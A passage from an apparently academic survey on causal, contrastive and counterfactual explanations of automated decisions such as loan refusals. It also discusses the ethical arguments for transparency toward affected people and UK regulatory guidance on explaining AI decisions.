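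This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that Ana is unsure of her payment record, since otherwise EX4 fails before the calculation starts. The second is that 0.8 is her probability for the formula lender *given* two missed payments. The figure would be higher if she thought that lender attracted people with bad records.

The partial explanation here lacks a fact about the lender rather than about Ana. A complete explanation would be "Ana missed two payments, and this lender deducts points for missed payments." An organisation that keeps its rule secret may therefore be giving an applicant only a partial explanation, even if it lists all her bad marks.

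Halpern and Pearl also judge partial explanations by their explanatory power. If someone thinks there is a tiny chance that a forest fire burned without oxygen, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation of the fire, but it has little explanatory power. Gärdenfors had measured this power by how likely the explanation makes the outcome seem to someone who hasn't yet learned of the outcome. By that measure, a falling barometer explains rain very well. Halpern and Pearl count only the contexts in which the explanation actually causes the outcome, so the barometer's power is zero.

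The two measures also disagree about Ana. Two missed payments make her non-approval certain whichever lender she has, so Gärdenfors's probability is 1. Halpern and Pearl's is 0.8, because they don't count the missed payments as a cause when the refusal was based on income alone.

More detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl admit they have no rule for trading off power, goodness and probability, so their definitions do not always determine which of two partial explanations is better.

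Halpern later replaced the single number with two probabilities. As Chockler and Halpern present them, the first is the probability that X is part of a cause when X and the outcome both occur. The second is the probability, over all the contexts the person considers possible, that setting X would guarantee the outcome. For Ana, "two missed payments" scores 0.8 on the first and 1 on the second.

Both numbers depend on which cases count as possible. Chockler and Halpern consider software that looks for brain tumours in scans. Hardly anyone in the general population has a tumour, so the software reports "no tumour" for almost any scan in which a given pixel has its ordinary value. That single pixel can then score highly on both numbers as an explanation of "no tumour", though no doctor would accept it. They propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having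 a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1.

### Why this rather than that

None of these definitions includes a foil. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds one by building Lipton's Difference Condition into structural causal models.

Miller answers the question "Why P rather than Q?" with a pair of values for the same variable or variables, one actual and one hypothetical. The actual value must be at least part of a cause of P. The hypothetical value must be at least part of a cause of Q in some situation that the model allows. The two must share no values, and the pair must include as many variables as these conditions permit. The pair is an explanation if it also meets counterparts of EX1 to EX4, so that the person accepts that P happened and Q didn't, and learns something from the answer.

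Ana might have expected a review or an approval. For each of her four figures, the table shows which values would have led to each outcome if the other three had stayed the same.

| Figure | Ana's value | Values that lead to a review | Values that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 to 44 | 45 or more |
| Debt | 10 | 0 to 5 | None |
| Years in job | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 0 |

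"Your debt was 10 rather than 0" explains why the lender refused Ana rather than sending her to a reviewer, but does not explain, on its own, why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Her missed payments explain both. With one missed payment she would have had 35 points and a review, and with none she would have had 45 points and an approval. So a letter that says "you would have done better with no missed payments" is true for either foil, but gives the exact number of missed payments only for approval.

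"On its own" matters because Miller's definition allows other variables to change too in the hypothetical situation. If Ana had no debt and only one missed payment, she would score 45, and her lack of debt would be one of the causes of her approval, so debt counts as part of the difference between refusal and approval. Similarly, in Miller's own example, a classifier labels an image "bee" rather than "fly" because the insect has four wings rather than two, and because it has a stinger. He counts each as a contrastive cause, though the label would change to "fly" only if both changed. Anyone who gives such an explanation should say whether changing one cause is enough to change the outcome.

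### Why this here but that there

People also compare two things that both happened. Bo has the same income, debt and years in his job as Ana, but no missed payments, and the lender approves him. Miller treats "Why did you refuse Ana but approve Bo?" as a separate kind of question, with an actual situation for each person and no imaginary foil. The answer again pairs two causes, one of Ana's refusal and one of Bo's approval, and no variable can have the same value in both.

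Only missed payments qualify, because Ana has two and Bo has none. Her income, debt and short time in the job all helped cause her refusal, but they don't qualify because Bo's are the same. This makes the answer shorter than the answer to "Why refused rather than approved?", where income and years in the job are also correct. But Ana would not learn from the comparison with Bo that three more years in her job would also get her the loan.

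Whoever picks the comparison therefore has a lot of influence over the explanation. If the lender compared Ana with Cy, who matches her except for an income of 50, the lender would explain the difference by income alone. Both answers are true, but they have no factors in common.

*Why this and not that?* (2025) presents a logical framework, drawing partly on Lipton, that makes the shared background explicit. In one of the problems it defines, the answer has three parts: what is true of the actual case, what would be true of the contrasting case, and what the two have in common. The shared part together with either of the others must guarantee the corresponding outcome, and the whole answer must be as short as possible. For Ana and Bo, the shared part would describe their income, debt and time in the job. Including it lets Ana see that a clean payment record would not be enough for somebody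 with twice her debts and half her income.

Miller's definition for two situations also covers changes to the system itself. If the lender halved the penalty for missed payments and Ana applied again with the same figures, she would score 35 and go to the reviewer. The change in the formula would explain the different decisions. AI developers often replace their models, so a user who asks why she got a different answer last month may need this kind of explanation.

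### Explanations to act on

An explanation that is correct about a model can still mislead someone who acts on it, because changing one input in the real world often changes others. Beckers imagines a lender that approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If her savings stayed the same, she would need an income just above 100,000. But a higher income would also increase her savings, so an income just above 85,000 would be enough.

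The lower figure is better news, but the applicant might conclude that her savings don't matter, spend some of them, and fail again. Beckers therefore requires a counterfactual explanation to include the conditions under which it holds. By his definition, the explanation is that the outcome was y because X was x rather than x′, and that x′ would have led to a different outcome. It must also specify which variables have to keep their actual values and which variables nobody may interfere with. In this case, the initial deposit must stay at 2,500 and savings must keep rising with income.

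His "sufficient explanations" have the same safeguard. Each consists of facts that guarantee an outcome whatever values the remaining variables take, as long as nobody interferes with the variables on a stated list. The smallest sufficient explanation of "refused" includes all four of Ana's figures, as it did under Strevens's procedure. The smallest one for "not approved" leaves out her debt, because someone with her income, time in the job and missed payments scores at most 35 even with no debt. This type of explanation shows Ana what is keeping her from a loan, while a counterfactual explanation shows her a change that would get her one.

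Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, these extra conditions make no difference, and several distinct notions of sufficiency, counterfactual dependence and cause become equivalent. Much of the software that generates advice for applicants assumes that inputs don't affect each other, which he thinks is rarely true. Ana's formula treats income and years in the job as separate inputs, and an income of 45 would get her approved. But if she gets that income by changing employers, her years in the job fall to 0 and she scores only 35, so she would need an income of 50 to be approved.

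Sufficiency is also harder to define for a neural network than for a formula that adds up points. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, looked for the smallest set of pixels an image classifier needed to give its original label when all other pixels were masked. In one photograph, a small patch was enough for the label "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to a kind of newt, even though the classifier labelled the full picture "ladybug". Whether a patch is sufficient can therefore depend on which other pixels are visible.

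How much of an image an explanation had to include also depended on what was being explained. For a photograph of a washbasin, a very small set of pixels produced the right label, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. A set that matched the original confidence and was also necessary for the label had to include 82% of the image. An explanation can thus be nearly complete for the label but very partial for the classifier's confidence in it.

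### What the definitions depend on

The modeller's choice of variables can determine whether an explanation exists. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television with sound but no picture. Its owner knows that a faulty picture tube could be responsible, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons nobody can identify. If the model leaves those reasons out, the faulty tube is at best a partial explanation, and there is no full one. A full explanation becomes available if the modeller names those reasons and makes them a variable. Halpern and Pearl compare this to people introducing gods to explain mysterious events.

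The same choice affects Ana's goodness of 0.8. The calculation treated the lender's identity as part of the outside context, as Halpern and Pass recommend for representing doubt about the model. If the modeller instead makes the lender's policy an ordinary variable, the missed payments count as part of a cause even when the income-only lender refuses her, because they would have mattered under a different policy. The goodness rises from 0.8 to 1, although nothing about Ana or the lenders has changed. Halpern and Pearl allow a modeller to rule out such imagined changes of policy, but the modeller has to notice the problem first.

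Researchers also disagree about what an actual cause is. Debt is a cause of Ana's non-approval under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, but not under the modified one. Under the original, we may also suppose that she had missed one payment rather than two, and then the debt would have determined whether she was approved.

Small changes in the wording of a definition can also change the length of an explanation. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under Halpern's definition, any one of the votes explains the win, but under a variant that Mothilal and colleagues used in 2021, only all three together do. For a photograph of a cat, Halpern's definition accepts the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws, as an explanation, while the variant requires all such sets together.

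Recent work has proposed other definitions, but there is still no settled one. Halpern and Pass generalise the definition so that it no longer needs structural causal models and can treat beliefs and "either-or" facts as causes. In their example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused with a secret 100-digit code. By the standard definition, his running away caused the explosion, because entering the right code would have prevented it. Their definition can depend on what Bob would have done if he had stayed, so that running away is a cause only if he knew the code. This seems closer to what an applicant wants to know, since an income of 45 is not much of an alternative if she has no way to earn it. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another definition, which also covers models whose equations allow more than one result.

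Explanations that meet these definitions are also hard to compute. Ana's four figures give 15 combinations to test as causes, but 100 inputs would give more than 10³⁰, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Chockler and Halpern say that computing explanations exactly is intractable, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. Software based on one of these definitions may therefore produce explanations that don't quite satisfy it.

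Contrastive definitions need a foil, but people often don't state one. For these cases, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, combines the explanations for every valid foil, so the answer includes any factor that is relevant to at least one of them. This avoids leaving out a relevant factor, but it can lose the advantage of having a foil. The combined answer for Ana contains all four of her figures, just like the answer to plain "Why refused?"

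A stated foil doesn't guarantee a short answer either. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates Lipton's condition directly into description logics, which are formal languages for storing facts and drawing conclusions from them. The translation collects the facts that establish P and the missing facts that would have established Q, then removes whatever the two collections share. The paper finds that this does not give a promising definition. A likely reason is that present and missing facts have little in common, so hardly anything cancels out. Miller's version avoids this by pairing values of the same variable, such as two missed payments and none. This works only if someone has already described both outcomes using the same variables.

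## Ethical arguments about how much transparency is owed

Someone who knows what would explain the lender's decision to refuse Ana may still doubt that the lender has to tell her. Explanations cost money and can reveal information an organisation wants to keep private, so a requirement to give them needs a justification. The usual justifications are that explanations help people find errors and bias, hold organisations to account and decide whether to trust a system. Vaassen argues that people would have a reason to want explanations even if errors, bias, accountability and trust were not a problem.

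### The GOV-1 case

He imagines that an algorithm called GOV-1 processes every application for a government job. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, and GOV-1 selects the best candidates. Careful analysis has shown beyond reasonable doubt that no team of people, other algorithm or combination of the two would select better ones. GOV-1 is also fair. Rejected applicants can have a different, non-AI system consider them, the government is accountable for GOV-1's mistakes, and the public trusts it. But applicants have no idea how GOV-1 weighs their answers.

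A student who wants a government job might have to choose between high grades and an international exchange, or between an extra maths credit and her role in the student union. She can't tell which would help, and GOV-1 may give weight to something everybody assumes is irrelevant. She also can't weigh the job against a family, friendships or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up to get it. The right to a second opinion comes too late, because she can use it only after making these choices.

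Vaassen argues that opaque systems that make life-changing decisions undermine people's autonomy, meaning their ability to direct their lives by their own goals. People prepare for such decisions, for example by studying, gaining experience or driving carefully. To prepare well, they need to know what affects the decisions. They can learn this from causal explanations, but an opaque system leaves them without any. Most moral theories give autonomy some weight, so there is a moral reason to make these systems transparent to the people they affect.

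He adds that people who cannot tell how to reach an outcome are less responsible for whether they reach it. A government that used GOV-1 could hardly blame applicants for preparing badly.

According to Vaassen, writers on AI have mostly overlooked this reason. A survey of more than 100 texts on explainable AI listed 28 things people want from it, and none was the ability of affected people to influence outcomes.

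Philosophers could question whether the student has lost any autonomy. John Christman holds, roughly, that people are autonomous if their desires fit their rational beliefs, and a rational belief can be false. A student who reasonably but wrongly believes that political science will help her more than physics might then be fully autonomous. Vaassen replies that even Christman makes an exception for people whom a manipulator has misled in a way they would not accept. But the government in his example only fails to inform people rather than misleading them, so the exception does not clearly apply. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, suggests that anyone who objects to the word "autonomy" can say instead that explanations help people pursue their goals. This claim is harder to deny, though it may also carry less moral weight.

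### Robust links between inputs and outcomes

Vaassen thinks the student needs to know which changes to an application would robustly change the result, meaning across the situations in which the government uses the system. The student does not need GOV-1's weights or code. If a Twitter handle without numerals raised the chance of a job by 0.02 percent, and only for white women with a law degree from a foreign university, nobody would plan around it. But if almost everyone without a university degree fails, future applicants should know.

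This standard doesn't determine in advance how to describe the causes. People usually explain a committee's decision by its members' beliefs and goals, but a committee may mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names even though no member consciously thinks names matter. The name is then a robust cause that an account of the members' beliefs would omit.

Robust links are also easier to find than a full account of how a system works, because testers can vary the inputs and watch the outputs without examining the system's internals.

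One gap in the standard concerns links that affect very few people but matter greatly to them. If GOV-1 rejected every graduate of a university that had since closed, most applicants would have no use for this information, but for those graduates it would be the most important thing to know about GOV-1. Vaassen also says that an explanation must fit the affected person's needs and perspective. This suggests counting a link as robust if it holds across the situations that person might realistically be in.

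For the same reason, he wants people to receive several options rather than only the smallest change that would have worked. What counts as small depends on their circumstances. Someone with a family who wants a mortgage may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another district.

The argument looks weaker when a person can't change the factors that decide the outcome. Taylor considers a health insurer that rejects an applicant because of a pre-existing condition. Nothing the applicant does will get her this policy, but Taylor thinks the information still supports her autonomy, since she can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. Similarly, if GOV-1 gave great weight to a childhood spent abroad, a student who had never left home could give up on government and pursue something else. Causal explanations help people predict outcomes as well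 as influence them, so Vaassen's standard is still useful here. It is less useful when people have no alternatives, as with a patient who has only one possible insurer and no vote, and who would learn only that she can't change her situation.

Factors that nobody can change matter more for judging fairness. In 2020, many British school students received calculated grades in place of exams. Taylor recounts that the calculation included each school's expected performance, which lowered grades at underperforming schools. Students could not have changed their school's record, but knowing about this factor allowed people to object to it, and they did. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) similarly point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that asking "What would happen if I were male?" yields no useful advice but can reveal discrimination.

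### A right to explanation and duties of consideration

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) defends a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, and pursue them under the institution's rules, when an institution has power over them and they can't easily leave it. This includes planning and contesting decisions afterwards. She therefore thinks people are entitled to know what justifies the rules as well as how the rules produce decisions. The right burdens whoever has to provide the explanations, but she argues that this burden is tolerable.

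Taylor borrows this distinction between a good reason to provide explanations and a right to them, and is much less sure about the right. One difficulty is that the amount of detail people need depends on what they want to do with the explanation. If a bank turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history, that may be all she needs to know to plan her next application. But someone judging the bank's fairness needs to know whether the bank uses loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or only because it is associated with being well off. Taylor thinks judging fairness often requires a reason, meaning somebody's motivation and justification for using the factor.

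A right to explanation then runs into several problems. For complex systems, it may be impossible to tell reliably which factors made the difference. An automated system has no reasons in the human sense, and the company behind it may keep its own reasons secret. Even if explanations were available, banks, hospitals, police forces and social media companies would have to accept far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can act on that without knowing what inside the system causes it.

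An audit of outcomes can reveal unfairness that no single applicant could detect, because fairness depends on how the system treats other applicants. But an audit of GOV-1 would find nothing wrong, since its outcomes are as good as anyone could achieve, and the student would still be unable to plan. Taylor admits that a fuller version of the proposal would have to show how information about outcomes protects autonomy.

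Taylor's objections also damage Vaassen's argument less than they damage a general right to explanation. Vaassen asks only for robust links between inputs and outcomes, which testers may be able to find from outside the system. The student can plan around a preference for exchange students whether or not anybody had a reason for it. People who want to know if the preference is fair need a justification, but they can ask whoever chose the system's data and goals.

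Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and what they do. On their view, using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and the wrong lies in the decision rather than in the missing explanation. It seems to follow that a lender could wrong Ana even if she never asked for an explanation. The lender's employee may rely on an opaque score without knowing whether it reflects anything that should count, and giving Ana a clear explanation afterwards would not correct that.

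On this view, the system has to be transparent to the lender, whereas Vaassen's argument is about transparency to Ana. If the government published a reliable list of what improves an applicant's chances with GOV-1, the student could plan, but the officials using GOV-1 might still not know whether the items on it were good grounds for hiring anyone.

### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

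John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard they don't apply to people. Judges and committees rely on intuition and personal impressions that they can't put into words. They are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Since people accept a judge's reasons anyway, Zerilli and colleagues think people should also accept explanations of that kind from AI.

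In the same year, Alex London made a related argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. London concluded that carefully testing a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works.

These examples are less of a problem for Vaassen than they might seem. Patients who take aspirin know of a robust link between an input and an outcome, and he wants applicants to have the same kind of knowledge. Patients lack only knowledge of the mechanism, which he doesn't require. He also doesn't apply a double standard, because an opaque human committee would threaten the student's plans just as GOV-1 does.

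Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2021 that a double standard is justified in some situations, including some that involve automated transport. One reason to agree is that an explanation in terms of reasons relies on a shared understanding of how people think. Beaudouin and colleagues mention that an image classifier may take a dog for a wolf just because there is snow in the picture. "It looked like a wolf" would be a reasonable explanation from a person, but it would hide what went wrong in the classifier. Beaudouin and colleagues also describe a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, but the engineers who have to fix the car need to know far more.

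Scale is another reason. A hiring committee's strange preference affects the people who apply to that committee, but one in GOV-1 would affect everyone who wanted a government job.

Uwe Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, questions whether people and AI are equally opaque. People who believe they are often cite experiments on "choice blindness". In one, researchers asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made.

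Peters points out that when participants later chose between the same faces, they kept picking the one they had defended. In another experiment, researchers asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them about which view they had endorsed. Many accepted the false report, and the change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

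Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, people will criticise her. She therefore has a motive to make experience count from then on, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time.

A separate program that explains a model's outputs does not change how the model produces them. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation program cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The model would keep using ethnicity until a programmer noticed and corrected it.

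This difference is real, but it helps future applicants more than the person the recruiter has just rejected, whose explanation was unfaithful whatever the recruiter does next. The evidence also concerns faces and policy statements rather than hiring, and Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. The contrast may be weaker for chatbots, since any reason a chatbot gives becomes part of the text it uses to generate the rest of the conversation. But that reason would not normally affect how it treats the next applicant.

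### The costs of disclosure

The commitment that Peters counts as an advantage also has a disadvantage for the person who makes it. Beaudouin and colleagues include lost flexibility among seven drawbacks of explanation, because a decision-maker who gives a reason may later have to apply it to a case it doesn't suit. The other six are the work of designing explanations, lost accuracy, record storage, the exposure of trade secrets, conflicts with aims such as security, and slower innovation.

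Requiring explanations can harm the public. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminals move 1–2% of the world's GDP each year and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money. Banks cite the lack of explanations as one reason for not adopting more accurate detection systems, so a strict demand for explanations could help money launderers. Explanations can also conflict with privacy. If an airport gate deletes travellers' facial data, the airport can't later explain why the gate refused someone entry.

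Disclosure can also encourage gaming, which means meeting a criterion without having the quality it is supposed to indicate. In Vaassen's example, people learn that GOV-1 favors debate club members. Students who have no interest in debating join the clubs, the clubs get worse at teaching people to argue, and membership stops being a useful sign of ability.

How serious this gaming is depends on how easily people can show the sign without having the quality. If Ana stops missing payments to raise her score, the lender gets a customer who pays on time. Joining a debate club is easier than learning to debate, so an employer who expects gaming could test the skill directly. Fraud detection is a harder case because the people with the most to gain from an explanation are the ones the system exists to catch. Beaudouin and colleagues think the system's workings should remain secret. That seems right,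 but it leaves an innocent customer whose account is frozen with no way of knowing why.

Vaassen also worries that disclosure might further advantage people who are already well placed. If a degree from an expensive private university helps, publishing this will mostly benefit families who can afford one, so he thinks keeping it quiet might be justifiable. But those families can often find out from contacts or paid advisers, and then secrecy protects their advantage. Disclosure at least lets everyone else object to the criterion, as people did with the school grades.

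C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can also limit experts. If they have to justify their judgements to outsiders, they may restrict themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow, and give up those that take years of training to appreciate. Vaassen thinks this applies to AI too, since people often use it to find patterns they can't see themselves. If those patterns become public and look absurd, organisations may switch to a less reliable system whose reasons look more respectable.

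Nguyen's worry counts most against a rule that the public must find every reason convincing. The student needs to know that an exchange year helps, but doesn't have to agree that it should. Experts can also check reasons on other people's behalf. In *What are the contextual factors?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends this for some complex cases. It suggests, for example, that a patient may prefer to have a doctor review the reasons and reach an independent conclusion. Some pressure would remain, though, because a minister who had to announce that GOV-1 favours sitar players would probably replace it, however well it worked.

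### Two schemes for fitting transparency to the situation

Since these costs and benefits vary so much between situations, some writers have proposed procedures for deciding how much to explain in each one. Beaudouin and colleagues begin with four contextual factors:

- the audience's expertise and the time it has;
- the harm the system could do;
- the laws and fundamental rights involved;
- the operator's own need for explanations, for example to get a safety certificate.

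The organisation then looks at which technical tools are available and chooses the explanation whose benefits to society most exceed its costs. It might explain the whole system, as a car's user manual does, or a single decision, or both. In general, greater potential harm justifies a more expensive explanation.

Many of the costs are hard to measure, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating them low, medium or high. The result then depends a lot on who does the rating, and a company is likely to rate the cost of revealing its secrets as high. Adding up costs and benefits also lets small savings for many people outweigh a serious loss to one applicant, which a right to explanation would normally prevent.

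The ICO bases its scheme on research that included members of the public. Its five factors are the sector, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. It uses them to decide which of six kinds of explanation to put first:

- rationale: why the system produced this outcome;
- responsibility: who is behind the system and whom to contact;
- data: what information went into the decision and where it came from;
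- fairness: what the organisation did to prevent bias;
- safety and performance: how well the system works and how the organisation tested it;
- impact: what the decision means for the person.

Of the ICO's types of explanation, the rationale is the closest to a causal explanation of the outcome. The ICO is more concerned with what to say in an explanation, and its five factors do not include cost, whereas Beaudouin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much to spend on explaining.

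The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, according to a notice on the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

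Since 12 May 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, has been legally required to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A consultation on draft automated-decision guidance closed on 29 May 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming. For now, organisations have the 2020 scheme, which may change.

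Both schemes leave organisations to work out what each audience wants. Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, proposes asking the audiences themselves. Patel interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, first responders and AI developers, about incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel concluded that an explanation must be technically accurate, but that whether it is adequate depends mainly on the recipient's context and how they intend to use it. Patel used the interviews to test whether the method could turn people's questions into software requirements, not whether the resulting explanations would help anyone.

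### A film, a triage alert and a job

For a film recommendation, a medical triage alert and a job refusal, the two schemes give roughly these results:

| Situation | Beaudouin and colleagues | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | A light explanation, since little is at stake | The basic rationale and who is responsible |
| Triage alert | Something short for staff, and detailed records for investigators | Impact, safety and performance |
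| Job refusal | The main factors, or changes that would have helped, within limits set by gaming and trade secrets | Rationale, data and fairness |

Film recommendations are the easiest case, since little in a viewer's life depends on them. Beaudouin and colleagues use a Netflix recommendation as an example of a decision where the costs of a detailed explanation would outweigh its benefits. But Taylor describes a YouTube viewer who gets a conspiracy video because it resembles videos she has watched before. This seems less harmless once she learns that people who watch such videos are more likely than others to binge. Millions of these recommendations could harm society, even though each one matters little to her. The ICO likewise warns that low-impact systems can raise questions of fairness, for example if job adverts for leadership roles target men. It may be enough to give viewers a one-line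 explanation and to give researchers or regulators a much fuller account.

Suppose software in an emergency department flags a patient as likely to get worse within hours, and the nurse who sees the alert may have only a minute to act. Beaudouin and colleagues recommend a simple explanation when time is short, and think experts may sometimes need less explanation because they can recognise when a tool is likely to go wrong. They also warn that users come to trust a reliable system too much, so the nurse may be least prepared on the rare occasion when it fails. The ICO wants staff to have explanations detailed enough to help them reason about the evidence and understand the model's limits. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (2020), a workshop paper by Beaudouin and colleagues, lists layered explanations, which are one way to provide this detail without delaying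 the nurse. She sees the main point first and can open further detail if something looks wrong.

The patient mostly needs to know what happens next and whether the system is safe, which the ICO would put first. The autonomy argument adds little here, since people don't arrange their lives to do well at triage. Patients whom the software fails to flag may come to the most harm, yet they get no alert and so nobody explains anything to them. Only stored records would let an investigator find out why the software missed them, which is a good reason to pay for the records. Beaudouin and colleagues note that storage can be a serious constraint. By one account they cite, a data recorder in a self-driving car could keep only the last three hours of driving.

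The job applicant has time to read an explanation and a strong interest in it. Hiring also has a history of discrimination, and people can change many of the relevant factors, so the ICO's scheme favours explaining fairness, data and rationale together. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the 2026 draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations", which would exclude a list of nodes.

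According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the regulator also expects employers to tell jobseekers how they use automated decisions, explain the right to challenge a decision and ask for human review, and check for bias every month. Even if the government in Vaassen's example did all of this with GOV-1, the student still wouldn't know whether to go on the exchange.

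To meet his standard, an employer would have to publish the factors that robustly matter before people apply. The ICO recommends giving some information in advance, but mainly to teach the public about AI. Both schemes are designed mostly for someone who has already received a decision, but the student needs the information when she is choosing her courses, which may be years before she applies for anything.

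## Tests that vary a model's inputs

To find out whether an exchange year helps applicants with GOV-1, a tester can submit the same questionnaire twice, changing only the answer about the exchange year. If the result changes, the exchange year was a difference-maker for that applicant. Deciding which answers to change is harder, because a form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion combinations. Researchers have therefore written software that searches for informative ones.

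### Searching for the nearest different outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people about a change to their data, ideally the smallest one, that would have produced a different outcome. For Ana, such a counterfactual explanation might be "the lender would have approved you if your income had been 45 rather than 30 and everything else had stayed the same".

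The search resembles training with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the example. For a person with data x, it looks for altered data x′ that make this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises missing that target, and d penalises moving far from the person's real data. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random points can produce several different explanations.

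The result then depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value, and adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

They tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT admission test and their race. One black student had a below-average prediction, and they searched for changes that would have made it average:

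| Distance | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The student's real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

With the unscaled distance, the search returns a grade average above the maximum on the usual four-point scale. Before the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the same search also gave this student a race of −0.3.

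The change of race in this student's explanation is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The explanations for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race didn't matter to those students' predictions. A counterfactual explanation describes only some of the factors an outcome depends on.

Photographs cause a different problem. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers run almost the same search, and find barely visible changes that make the classifier give the picture an entirely different label. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person looking at the picture. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the altered input should be one that could really occur, and that researchers needed a better way to describe real images before they could rely on the method for photographs.

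### What is present and what is missing

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, addressed this problem and also gave absent features a role, an idea they took from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. The symptoms the patient has are "pertinent positives", and the missing ones are "pertinent negatives".

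For a network that reads handwritten digits, a pertinent negative is a small amount of ink that would change the label if somebody added it. In one of their examples, a short horizontal line at the top would turn a 3 into a 5, so the network reads a 3 partly because that line is missing. If x is the image and δ is the added ink, the software minimises

c × f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

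The first term, f(δ), is high while the original label still has the highest score, and stops falling once another label leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms add up the absolute and squared sizes of the pixel changes, which keeps the addition small and limits it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses ordinary digits and rebuilds them. It rebuilds images poorly when they don't look like digits, so the last term penalises unnatural additions. The constants c, β and γ set how much each term counts.

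To find a pertinent positive, the software instead looks for a small part of the existing ink that is enough for the model to give the same label when everything else is blank.

A pertinent negative is a contrastive explanation, but its foil is whichever other label is easiest for the search to reach. Someone who expected an 8 may therefore get an explanation of why the digit is a 3 rather than a 5. The method also needs a definition of "missing". For white digits on black, a black pixel counts as missing. For colour pictures, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty, which is more arbitrary.

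Pertinent positives can also be fragile. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug patch would qualify as a pertinent positive, but it lost its label when a few more pixels were visible.

### When changing one feature changes others

A search that changes features separately may find a combination that no action would produce. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) wanted to give people recourse, meaning a change they can realistically make to get a better outcome next time. The lender in Beckers's example, who counts income plus five times savings, also appears in their paper, *Algorithmic Recourse*. The nearest counterfactual adds 5,000 to the applicant's savings of 25,000.

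Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action instead, and use a structural causal model to work out what each action would lead to. For a pay rise from 75,000 to 85,000, the calculation has three steps:

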